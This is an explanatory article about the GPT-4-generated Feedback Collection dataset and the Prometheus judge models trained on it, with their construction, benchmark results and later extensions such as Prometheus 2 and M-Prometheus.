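# The Feedback Collection: the GPT-4-written dataset behind the Prometheus evaluator

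## What is the Feedback Collection, and how did GPT-4 write it?

The Feedback Collection is a dataset for training language models to grade the answers of other language models. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, the internet company NAVER, the University of Washington and MIT published it in October 2023, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote nearly all of its text. The dataset contains 100,000 graded answers, each with the question it answers, the rules for grading it, an example of a top-scoring answer and a written explanation of the grade. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe the dataset in *Prometheus*, along with the grading models of the same name that they trained on it. They presented the work at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in May 2024.

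### Why the authors wanted an alternative to GPT-4

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that grades other models' answers. Researchers use one for open-ended questions, such as a request for a travel blog post, because a short program can't mark the answers as it would a multiple-choice test. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so a good answer that uses different words scores lower. People grade such answers much better, but they are slow and expensive.

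GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed like a workable alternative to human graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. It was also faster and cheaper, and it could explain its choices.

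By the autumn of 2023 many researchers graded this way, and Kim and colleagues had three objections. First, GPT-4 is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it or improve it as a judge, and a private company controls the tool that academics use to compare models. Second, OpenAI could change the model without its users having any say, so a researcher who repeated an evaluation later might get different scores. Third, grading was expensive. They estimated that grading four kinds of model in four sizes each on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. If that means 16,000 graded answers, the price is about 12.5 cents per answer, which adds up quickly for a laboratory that re-tests a model after every change.

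There was already good evidence for the complaint about changing versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the numbers were prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so part of the drop may reflect a new default answer more than a lost skill. Even so, the same prompt had begun to produce different results, which is a problem for anyone using GPT-4 as a measuring instrument. The problem is not limited to GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was run twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of helpful to harmful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two runs.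 Cost is also still a motive, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives it as the reason for research on open judges, including Prometheus.

Kim and colleagues wanted to keep GPT-4's ability to grade by whatever rules a user writes. Someone building a chatbot, for example, may care whether its answers are playful or culturally sensitive. Earlier datasets for training judges mostly used one general standard, such as helpfulness. Kim and colleagues also found in their first experiments that even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, was poor at grading by custom rules.

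To address this, they had GPT-4 produce examples of such grading and trained a smaller open model on them. Training an existing model further on examples of one task is called fine-tuning. It is called distillation when the examples are the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

To find out whether a judge trained this way is any good, researchers compare its scores with those of people or of a stronger model, usually by the Pearson correlation. For two sets of scores *x* and *y* on the same answers, it is

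$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. The value runs from -1 to 1. It is 1 when the two sets rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 when a high score in one tells you nothing about the score in the other. A judge that always marks one point below a person still gets a perfect 1, because the formula compares each score only with the average of its own set.

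### What a record contains

Each record has six parts. Four of them are the input to the evaluator model:

- The **instruction** is a request that a user might put to a chatbot.
- The **response** is the answer to be graded.
- The **score rubric** is one criterion, phrased as a question, with a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.
- The **reference answer** is an answer that would earn a 5.

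The evaluator has to produce the other two, which are the feedback (a written explanation) and the score (a whole number from 1 to 5). In a follow-up paper, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write the task as a function,

$$f: (i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v_r, s), \qquad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

with *i* for the instruction, *r* for the response, *a* for the reference answer, *e* for the rubric, *v* for the feedback and *s* for the score. The feedback comes before the score for a reason. A language model writes from left to right, so a score at the end can draw on the explanation before it.

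The rubric and the reference answer are meant to make the judge's job easier. A judge that sees only a question and a response has to decide what matters in an answer, work out what a good answer would be, and then compare the response with it. Kim and colleagues reasoned that a model given both the rubric and the reference answer could concentrate on the comparison. This is consistent with an earlier result from Zheng and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, once in each order. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

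Kim and colleagues' code release includes the text template for each record. The template opens with an instruction to grade strictly by the rubric. Six of its nine input slots hold the rubric (the criterion and five score descriptions). The output has one slot for the feedback and one for the score, separated by a fixed marker so that a program can find the score.

An item from the appendix of *Prometheus* shows how the parts fit together. It comes from the Feedback Bench, a test set that the authors made by the same procedure as the training data. The instruction is to explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. The criterion reads: "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?" The descriptions of the scores run, in short:

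1. Jargon makes the response incomprehensible to a non-expert.
2. There is some explanation, but the response still leans heavily on jargon.
3. The response is somewhat clear but could still be hard going.
4. A non-expert could follow most of it, apart from a few complex terms.
5. The response is completely clear and does not rely on jargon.

The reference answer compares plants to little chefs whose ingredients are sunlight, water and carbon dioxide. It also compares leaves to solar panels and roots to straws. The response to be graded starts with "a biochemical reaction", gives the chemical formula of glucose, and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts without explaining either, although it ends with a plain one-sentence summary. Its score is 3. In its feedback, GPT-4 listed the terms that could confuse a student and recommended a simple analogy and a step-by-step description.

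Most of that is fair, but GPT-4 also credited the response with using analogies to make the subject more relatable, and the response contains no analogies.

### From 50 rubrics to 20,000 instructions

Kim and colleagues each wrote detailed rubrics by hand for qualities they considered important in a model's answers, producing 50 "seed" rubrics in total. GPT-4 wrote the rest in response to four prompts, which they print in full.

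In the first prompt, the researchers showed GPT-4 four randomly chosen seed rubrics as examples and asked it to brainstorm a new one that would be useful to people in some practical setting. This technique, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training, is called in-context learning. The 50 seed rubrics allow 230,300 different sets of four, so GPT-4 would rarely have seen the same set twice.

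Using another prompt, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase the new rubrics, keeping the meaning but varying the wording and sentence structure. They wanted the finished judge to be able to apply a familiar criterion even when it was worded differently. Ten rounds of brainstorming and paraphrasing produced 1,000 rubrics. Some may be rewordings of others, in which case the dataset covers fewer than 1,000 distinct criteria.

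A rubric needs questions that suit it. As the researchers point out, a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss is irrelevant to a mathematics problem. So they had GPT-4 write 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in total, each with a reference answer. The prompt required the criterion to be central to each instruction but not openly mentioned in it. Instructions also couldn't be generic or easy, and had to read like something a user would ask an AI model.

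The researchers asked GPT-4 to make the reference answer as detailed as possible, unless the rubric was about brevity, and to match "how a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally answer". A 5, the top score in the Feedback Collection, therefore stands for a good GPT-4 answer from 2023, in GPT-4's style, and a judge trained on the dataset learns to compare responses with answers of that kind.

### Responses written to fit a score

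For each instruction, GPT-4 then wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback for each response. The totals follow from simple multiplication:

$$1{,}000 \text{ rubrics} \times 20 \text{ instructions} \times 5 \text{ responses} = 100{,}000 \text{ records}$$

The Feedback Collection has 20,000 records for each score. Every instruction needed two different answers worth a 5, one to serve as the reference answer and the other as a response to grade.

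In the Feedback Collection, the score came before the response, the reverse of ordinary grading. GPT-4 received a score, along with the instruction, the rubric and the reference answer, and had to write a response that would deserve that score. In the same reply, it had to write feedback that explained why the response deserved the score and repeated the score in the last sentence. The photosynthesis feedback, for example, ends with "So the overall score is 3."

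The score in each record is therefore the score GPT-4 was told to match when writing the response. No person or model in the procedure graded the finished response without already knowing that score. If GPT-4 was told to write a response worth a 2 but wrote one that most readers would give a 4, the label would still be 2, and GPT-4 would still have written feedback to justify a 2.

GPT-4 was given each score in advance and wrote feedback to match it. Even people who work with the data can misread this. *PHUDGE* (Deshwal and Chawla, 2024), which presents a smaller judge trained on the Feedback Collection, describes the dataset's feedback and scores as the output of GPT-4 acting as an evaluator.

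Choosing a score first and having GPT-4 write a response to match mainly helps to balance the data. If most of the training examples have a score of 5, a model can do well in training by giving 5 most of the time, a habit that Kim and colleagues call decision bias. Scores for real answers tend to be lopsided in this way. For a comparison model, the researchers used FLASK, a dataset of graded answers from 15 language models, and found its scores so skewed towards 5 that they cut 67,500 responses to 30,000 to get equal numbers for each score. Writing responses to order gives equal numbers from the start. It also provides plenty of bad and mediocre answers, which the researchers believed nobody had tried to get from GPT-4 in this way before.

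They also tried to control length. Language models that act as judges tend to favour long answers. Zheng and colleagues showed this by taking 23 answers with numbered lists and padding each one with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 both preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. If the better responses in the Feedback Collection had also been longer, a model could have learned to score by length instead of by the rubric. So Kim and colleagues counted the sentences in each reference answer and told GPT-4 to write a response with the same number, whatever the score.

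GPT-4 did not always comply. In the photosynthesis item, the response has seven sentences and the reference answer has more than twice as many. Across the whole dataset, though, most responses at every score level were around 200 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). For the bias, it matters more that responses with different scores have similar lengths than that responses match the reference answers in length.

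The same prompt required GPT-4 to keep the rubric's keywords out of the response, because they would have given the judge an easy clue. The feedback also had to discuss the content of the response in detail instead of repeating the rubric.

The researchers built each record through a series of prompts, because when GPT-4 wrote all the parts in a single reply in early trials, the quality was very poor. The responses and feedback for different scores also came out much alike, so a judge trained on them couldn't have learned how a 2 differs from a 4. GPT-4 could still write the instruction together with its reference answer, and the response together with its feedback. Both pairings worked well and cost less than prompting for each part separately.

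### What the authors checked

Kim and colleagues then ran several automatic checks on the finished text. To see whether the rubrics repeated one another, they compared random pairs of criteria using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and found little overlap. They also measured the sentiment of the five score descriptions in each rubric and found that it became steadily more positive from 1 to 5. They wanted to avoid rubrics with a sudden jump, which might teach a judge to give a 1 for one missing detail.

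They measured how varied the wording was by calculating the share of distinct two-word and three-word sequences in each part of the dataset. A higher share means less repetition.

| Part of the record | Distinct two-word sequences | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Score rubric | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Instruction | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Reference answer | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Response | 0.32 | 0.77 |
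| Feedback | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The Prometheus paper calls this a moderate level of diversity, which seems right. The feedback is the most repetitive part, partly by design, because every piece had to use the same phrase to give the score. The rows are also hard to compare, because such ratios usually fall as the amount of text grows, and the dataset has a hundred times as many pieces of feedback as rubrics.

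The rubric check has a more serious limit because ROUGE-L measures shared words, and the researchers had told GPT-4 to paraphrase rubrics in different words. A rubric and its paraphrase could therefore pass as two unrelated criteria. Low overlap is good evidence that the rubrics vary in phrasing, but weaker evidence that they describe 1,000 different standards.

These all measure surface features of the text. They can show that the responses for each score are about equally long, but not that a response labeled 3 deserves a 3, that a reference answer is factually correct, or that the feedback describes the response accurately. The imaginary analogies in the photosynthesis item would pass them all. Somebody has to read the records to catch errors like that. When Kim, Suk and colleagues later built a second dataset from this one, they had five annotators read a sample of 200 items. The annotators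 checked whether the new feedback fitted the recorded verdict and the criterion, not whether the verdict was right.

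## How was Prometheus trained on it, and how well did it judge?

Kim and colleagues made Prometheus by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat, Meta's openly downloadable chatbot model from 2023, on the Feedback Collection. They trained two judges, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. On test items made the same way as the training data, Prometheus matched the recorded scores better than GPT-4 did. On other tests it agreed with GPT-4 only moderately, and two comparisons with human graders gave very different results.

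### The training recipe

During training, the model receives the four input parts of a record. It learns to write the feedback, then a marker (the word RESULT in square brackets), then the score. If *x* is the input and *y* is the output text, made up of *T* tokens, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of GPT-4's feedback and to the score, given all the preceding text. The loss covers only the output. When Kim and colleagues also trained the model to predict the input, it judged poorly. They also stress that the output can degenerate without the marker between feedback and score.

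This recipe treats the score like any other token. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that if the right score is 1, a model gets the same penalty whether it puts its remaining probability on 2 or on 5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *REAL* and name Prometheus as an example. Both groups train judges with a penalty that grows with the distance from the right score.

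Some of what Prometheus learned was the output format. Before this training, Llama-2-Chat rarely gave its score in a form that a program could find, so the researchers had to write rules to catch phrases such as "Score: 4 out of 5". They couldn't fix this by putting worked examples in the prompt, because many records already took up most of the 4,096-token limit.

The judges generated text with some randomness at test time because the researchers found that the feedback was not meaningful without it. As a result, the same judge can give the same response different scores. In the 2024 follow-up, Kim and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same items and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On three test sets, alpha was between 0.52 and 0.57 for Prometheus-13B and between 0.74 and 0.84 for GPT-4-1106,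 a version from November 2023. Because Prometheus is open, its users can avoid the version changes that made GPT-4 unreliable as a judge, but they still have to average several runs to get stable scores.

### How the student beat its teacher

The Feedback Bench has two parts. One reuses the 1,000 training rubrics with new instructions, and the other has 50 new rubrics. Kim and colleagues say in their main text that they generated the new rubrics in the same way as the training set, but they list these rubrics as hand-written in their overview of the test data. They compared random pairs of training and test rubrics and found little overlap in wording.

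On the unseen rubrics, Prometheus-13B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.860 with the recorded scores. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version that had generated the test data, reached only 0.743. The results on the seen rubrics were almost identical, at 0.861 and 0.742.

Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's output, beat GPT-4 on the test because the labels are the scores that the researchers told GPT-4 to aim for when writing the responses. If GPT-4 later gives a 3 to a response it wrote as a 2, the test counts this as an error, even if 3 is a reasonable score. Prometheus was trained on 20,000 responses that GPT-4 wrote when asked for a 2, so it can learn what such responses tend to look like and answer 2.

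Prometheus was therefore better than GPT-4 at recovering the intended score, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. The 0.743 is arguably more informative about the dataset than about GPT-4. It measures how closely the scores GPT-4 gave as a judge match the scores it was supposed to write the responses for, and the match is far from perfect. Random variation between runs probably explains only part of the gap, because GPT-4 agreed with itself much more closely on other tests.

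Kim and colleagues give much the same explanation, writing that it is "natural to beat GPT-4" on test data so similar to their model's training data. They add that GPT-4 looks less consistent because the comparison is between the scores it gave when grading and the scores from when it was writing.

### Agreement with GPT-4 on other tests

For a harder test, Kim and colleagues used three existing sets of prompts. Vicuna Bench and MT Bench each have 80 prompts for chatbots, and they wrote a rubric by hand for each prompt. FLASK has 200 prompts and 12 general rubrics, such as factuality and readability. The responses came from real chatbots, including Vicuna and ChatGPT, which had not been asked to write bad answers. This time GPT-4-0613 graded each response, and the researchers measured how closely other judges matched its grades.

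The table gives Pearson correlations. In the last three columns, the GPT-4 row shows how closely GPT-4's scores matched its own when it graded the same responses again.

| Judge | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-13B, no further training | 0.450 | 0.211 | -0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B, no further training | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
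| Llama-2-Chat-13B trained on FLASK data | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus-7B | 0.847 | 0.457 | 0.293 | 0.367 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Training on the Feedback Collection made Prometheus-13B a much better judge than the model it started from, and a better one than a Llama model five times its size. But its correlations of about 0.47 are far below its own 0.860 on the Feedback Bench and GPT-4's agreement with itself, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.95.

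Kim and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from differences in the instructions. The Feedback Collection's instructions are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ideas about traffic and air pollution, while the outside tests contain short questions, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics. This may explain part of the drop, but the responses and the meaning of the scores also changed, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

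One judge beat Prometheus on FLASK, by 0.517 to 0.467. It was another copy of Llama-2-Chat-13B, which the researchers had trained on a separate portion of FLASK's own data with the same 12 rubrics. Its advantage is not very robust, since the two models were practically level on rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. The FLASK-trained model was also worse on the other tests, and on the Feedback Bench it barely improved on the untrained model. The researchers advise that people who need a judge for one particular task will probably do best to collect feedback data for that task, if they can afford to.

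### Agreement with people

The best-known result in the paper comes from a small human study. The researchers drew 45 items at random from the Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, excluding mathematics and coding. Each item had its own rubric. Nine annotators worked in three groups, and each group compared feedback from a different pair of judges. Annotators scored the response, chose the better of two pieces of feedback, and gave reasons for rejecting the other.

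Prometheus-13B's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time, and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 79.57% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly for being too general or abstract. Their main complaint about Prometheus's feedback was that it was too critical.

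With 45 items, the difference between 0.897 and 0.882 means very little. If the items were a simple random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for Prometheus's correlation would run from about 0.82 to 0.94. The design may also have raised the correlations. Some of the responses came from the Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 had written them to cover the full range of scores from 1 to 5, and large differences in quality are easier to agree on. The annotation page also showed both pieces of feedback, with their scores, below the question about the annotator's own score. The researchers told annotators to answer in order, but someone who read ahead could have been influenced by a judge's score. Kim and colleagues mention human error, and say that beating GPT-4 would have been harder if the items had included mathematics and coding.

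In 2024, Kim and colleagues introduced a successor model and retested the original in a larger comparison that included FLASK's human scores. This time, the correlation with human scores was 0.449 for Prometheus-13B and 0.348 for Prometheus-7B. GPT-4-1106 reached 0.679, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had done very poorly in the first study, reached 0.450. In the same paper, they list the first Prometheus among the "weak evaluators".

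The human scores came from *FLASK* (2023), for which Ye, Kim and colleagues recruited ten people with degrees in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and economics. Three of them graded each item. The set includes mathematics and code, and covers 200 prompts and 2,000 judgments by the 2024 paper's count. Agreement among the graders was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.488), and Ye and colleagues noticed that the graders got tired and tended to choose middle scores. Such noise lowers the correlation for every judge, so it can't easily explain why Prometheus did so much worse than GPT-4 on the same human scores.

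The retest is better evidence of how well Prometheus grades ordinary chatbot answers, because it has many more judgments, a wider range of subjects and no responses written to fit a score. The 45-item study's one advantage is that it used a separate custom rubric for every item, which is the kind of grading Prometheus was made for, whereas FLASK's 12 rubrics are general. Prometheus may therefore be closer to GPT-4 on custom criteria, but 45 items are too few to establish that.

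Kim and colleagues also tested whether Prometheus scored the answer people preferred above the alternative, without giving it a reference answer. On 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13B model did so 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for Llama-2-Chat-13B without the Feedback Collection training and 88.7% for GPT-4. On a second set, which came from MT Bench and allowed ties, the figures were 57.7% for Prometheus, 52.3% for Llama-2-Chat and 63.9% for GPT-4.

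### Two examples of its feedback

A correlation compares only the scores. The appendix of *Prometheus* includes complete feedback from several judges, and in two of the examples the explanation does not match the score.

In the first, a man called Suresh stands facing a pole just after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls exactly to his right. The user asks which way he is facing. The sun is in the east, so the shadow points west, which means Suresh is facing south. ChatGPT's response first gave the answer as west, then as east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct answer, south, and scored the response 3. Prometheus scored it 1, with longer and more forceful criticism, but its feedback wrongly stated that Suresh was facing west.

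The annotators found GPT-4's feedback too abstract. The feedback is rather brief, and a score of 3 seems generous for a response that contradicts itself and ends with the wrong answer. But GPT-4's feedback would have given the user the right direction, and Prometheus's would not. Feedback that sounds specific can win a comparison like this even when it is wrong, which is a reason for caution about the 58.62%.

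The second example is a C++ program that should count how often a given word appears in a file. The program stores the target word in a variable, but its loop reads each word of the file into that same variable. It therefore compares every word with itself and counts all the words in the file. GPT-4 found this bug, along with a call to a function that the program never defines, and gave a 3. Prometheus gave a 5. It called the program correct and praised it for neither checking whether the file exists nor creating it, although the program attempts both.

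The researchers also show feedback from Code-Llama, a programming model they fine-tuned on the Feedback Collection. It gave the program a 3 and suggested better error handling, which they present as a benefit of starting from a model trained on code. But it also described the counting as correct, missing the main bug. Because its score matched GPT-4's, a correlation would still count this as a success.

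### Which parts of a record helped

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B model, leaving out a different part of the records each time, to find out what each part contributes. The table gives Pearson correlations with the intended scores on the Feedback Bench and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench.

| Version of Prometheus-7B | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
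|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without the feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The reference answer made the biggest difference in all three columns. The researchers think this supports their idea that a judge does better when it doesn't have to work out a good answer for itself. Ye and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared GPT-4's scores with those of human graders. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation from 0.732 to 0.566, a larger drop than removing the rubric or the written explanation caused.

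Removing the rubric hardly changed the correlation on seen rubrics, but lowered it by about 0.10 on unseen rubrics and on Vicuna Bench. Kim and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the rubric to handle unfamiliar material. But on unseen rubrics, the 7B model without any rubric still reached 0.745, about the same as GPT-4 with the rubric. A judge must therefore be able to infer much of the intended score from the response and the reference answer alone, which makes the Feedback Bench a weak test of whether a judge follows a user's own rules.

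The benefit of training on written feedback has been less consistent in later experiments. In 2023, leaving feedback out of training lowered the correlation on unseen rubrics from 0.847 to 0.673. Chiang and colleagues later trained Mistral-7B, a newer open model, on the same dataset with ordinary fine-tuning. On the Feedback Bench it did slightly better without feedback, at 0.890 against 0.872, which fits with a later finding that a small classifier can do nearly as well as a judge on in-domain tests. On other benchmarks, though, leaving feedback out lowered Mistral-7B's correlation, from 0.413 to 0.355 on FLASK, from 0.463 to 0.429 on Vicuna Bench, and from 0.480 to 0.279 on MT Bench. With Llama-3.1-8B, feedback improved the results on FLASK and Vicuna Bench but worsened them on MT Bench.

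## What was later built from the dataset?

Models trained on the Feedback Collection learn to score one response at a time. In May 2024, its creators turned it into a second dataset, the Preference Collection, for training judges to choose the better of two responses. They used both datasets to build Prometheus 2, a judge that can score single responses and compare pairs. Other researchers have since extended the data to new languages, mixed it into larger training sets, and used it to test new ways of training a judge.

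### The Preference Collection

Choosing the better of two responses to the same instruction is known as pairwise ranking. Kim and colleagues made training data for it by rearranging records they already had. The five responses to each instruction in the Feedback Collection make ten pairs:

$$20{,}000 \text{ instructions} \times \binom{5}{2} = 200{,}000 \text{ records}$$

The instructions, reference answers and criteria are unchanged, but the judge no longer sees the descriptions of the five scores. Response A and response B each win in half of the records, so a model gains nothing by always favouring one position.

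The response with the higher intended score counted as the better one. GPT-4-1106 then wrote a comparison of the two, with the better response identified in the prompt. It had to discuss their similarities and differences, give the verdict only at the end, and draw on the reference answer without mentioning it.

Any mistakes in the old labels therefore carry over to the new ones. If GPT-4 wrote a better response when aiming for a 2 than when aiming for a 3, the new label marks the worse response as the winner. Ranking tolerates more error than scoring, because only the order of the two responses has to be right. But 80,000 of the 200,000 pairs are just one point apart, and their order is the easiest to get wrong.

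Human annotators checked 200 records and found that the comparison fitted the verdict in 99.5% of cases and the criterion in 98.5%. The close match with the verdict is unsurprising, since GPT-4 knew the verdict when it wrote the comparison. In 88% of cases, the annotators also preferred the new comparison to the two original pieces of feedback joined together.

### Prometheus 2 and weight merging

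The simplest way to get a judge that can both score and rank is to train one model on both datasets. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the model scored responses less accurately than one trained only on the Feedback Collection. So they trained two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and combined their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In its basic form, this is a weighted average:

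$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here $\theta_d$ is the weights of the model trained on direct assessment (scoring), $\theta_p$ is the weights of the model trained on pairwise ranking, and $\alpha$ is the share given to the first model. The researchers chose DARE-Linear, a variant that randomly discards some of the changes each training run made to the base model and scales up the rest before combining them. Over four scoring tests, the 7B model's average correlation was only slightly higher with DARE-Linear (0.660) than with a plain average (0.652).

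The base models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, both open models from Mistral AI. The table shows what each kind of training added. "Scoring" is the average Pearson correlation with GPT-4-1106 on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. "Ranking" is the average percentage agreement with human choices on three sets of response pairs.

| Training | Mistral-7B, scoring | Mistral-7B, ranking | Mixtral-8x7B, scoring | Mixtral-8x7B, ranking |
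|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1 | 0.541 | 74.6 |
| Feedback Collection only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
| Preference Collection only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Both, in one model | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Both, merged | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Merging gave the best result in every column. Kim and colleagues report two FLASK results for the merged 7B model, 0.659 in this comparison and 0.617 in their main results. With the lower figure, its scoring average would be 0.610, still the highest for that model.

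Learning to compare responses apparently helps a model score them. The gain doesn't seem to come merely from averaging two models, because when Kim and colleagues merged two copies of Mistral-7B that had both trained on the Feedback Collection, with different random seeds, the scoring average fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.517. They say they can't fully explain why learning to compare helps, but their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough for the merged model to keep both skills and different enough for each to add something.

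Prometheus 2 was clearly better than the first Prometheus. On FLASK, the 7B model's correlation with human scores was 0.545 and the 8x7B model's was 0.555, which closed about half the gap between Prometheus-13B and GPT-4-1106. The 7B model's correlation with GPT-4-1106 was higher than Prometheus-13B's by 0.17 on Vicuna Bench, 0.14 on MT Bench and 0.16 on FLASK. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that correlations with proprietary judges rose by at least 0.2 on every benchmark.

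### How much came from the base model?

Part of that improvement came from a better starting model. With no training as a judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct already matched Prometheus-7B on Vicuna Bench, where their correlations with GPT-4-1106 were 0.486 and 0.484. It did much better on FLASK (0.448 to 0.352) and worse only on MT Bench (0.284 to 0.378). On two of the three tests, switching to a newer model of the same size helped at least as much as training the older one on 100,000 records.

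The Feedback Collection still helped the newer models with scoring. Training on it alone raised the average by 0.12 for Mistral-7B and by 0.08 for Mixtral. But it also made Mixtral much worse at ranking. Mixtral's accuracy on human-judged pairs from MT Bench fell from 71.4% to 53.1%, when guessing would get about 50%. Kim and colleagues warn that an open model trained on one or two formats loses the flexibility to evaluate in others, such as a 10-point scale or a checklist.

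The size of the base model also affected the judge's consistency. Over three runs on the same items, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.53 and 0.60 for Prometheus-2-7B, hardly better than for the first Prometheus, and between 0.64 and 0.79 for the 8x7B model.

Training also made the judges more dependent on the reference answer. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B's correlation with FLASK's human scores dropped from 0.545 to 0.425, while untrained Mistral-7B's dropped only from 0.374 to 0.331. The trained judge was still better, but many users grading a chatbot's answers won't have a reference answer for each question.

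### M-Prometheus: new records in five languages

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem and extended the data beyond English. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, use the original 1,000 rubrics to write new instructions and responses in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They included a reference answer for only half of the instructions, so that a judge would learn to work with or without one. The rubrics and the feedback stayed in English.

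Each language has 10,000 scored responses and 10,000 pairs. Claude wrote responses to fit each score from 1 to 5, the same method used for the original. But the researchers paired the responses more selectively, matching each 5 with every lower score and each 4 with the 2. Only one pair in five is a single point apart, compared with four in ten in the Preference Collection, so fewer pairs should have the worse response marked as the winner. The researchers also added 80,000 translations, again written to fit a score, and included both original collections.

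They trained 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They also trained the 7B model on only the original two collections, which shows what the older data adds to a newer model. RewardBench is an English test of choosing between two answers, M-RewardBench is its translation into 23 languages, and MM-Eval is a similar test written mostly by native speakers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on each test.

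| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Qwen2.5-7B, original collections | M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | M-Prometheus-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| M-RewardBench | 78.0 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 |
| MM-Eval | 66.1 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| Literary translation (rank correlation with people) | 0.177 | 0.284 | 0.435 | 0.311 | 0.479 |
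| Picking the best of 30 answers (win rate, %) | 55.9 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 54.6 | 64.4 |

In the last test, the judge scored 30 answers from a small model and picked the highest-scoring one. The win rate is how often that answer should beat the small model's ordinary answer, so 50% means the judge didn't help.

The original collections made almost no difference to scores on RewardBench and M-RewardBench, and slightly lowered the score on MM-Eval. They improved results on translation and on picking the best answer, the two tests in which the judge scores one text at a time, as in the Feedback Collection.

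M-Prometheus was much better than its base model on both of these tests and on MM-Eval, but the 7B and 14B versions were worse on RewardBench and M-RewardBench. Only the 3B version beat its base model on all five tests. The 14B version lost 2.7 points in English, which is not trivial, although Pombal and colleagues describe M-Prometheus's English performance as nearly the same as the base model's.

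Pombal and colleagues compared newly written records with translations of the existing ones in three languages. The new records gave better results on every test except M-RewardBench, which is itself a translation. Translating would have been cheaper, and an earlier project, Hercule (2024), had done it for six languages, training a separate judge for each.

Kim and colleagues' open-source software, prometheus-eval, carried the format over as well, and Pombal and colleagues used it to train their models.

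### Better ways to train on the same records

Other researchers kept the Feedback Collection as it was and changed the training method. Chiang and colleagues had the judge give a weighted average of the possible scores instead of a single whole number:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot p(k \mid x, c)$$

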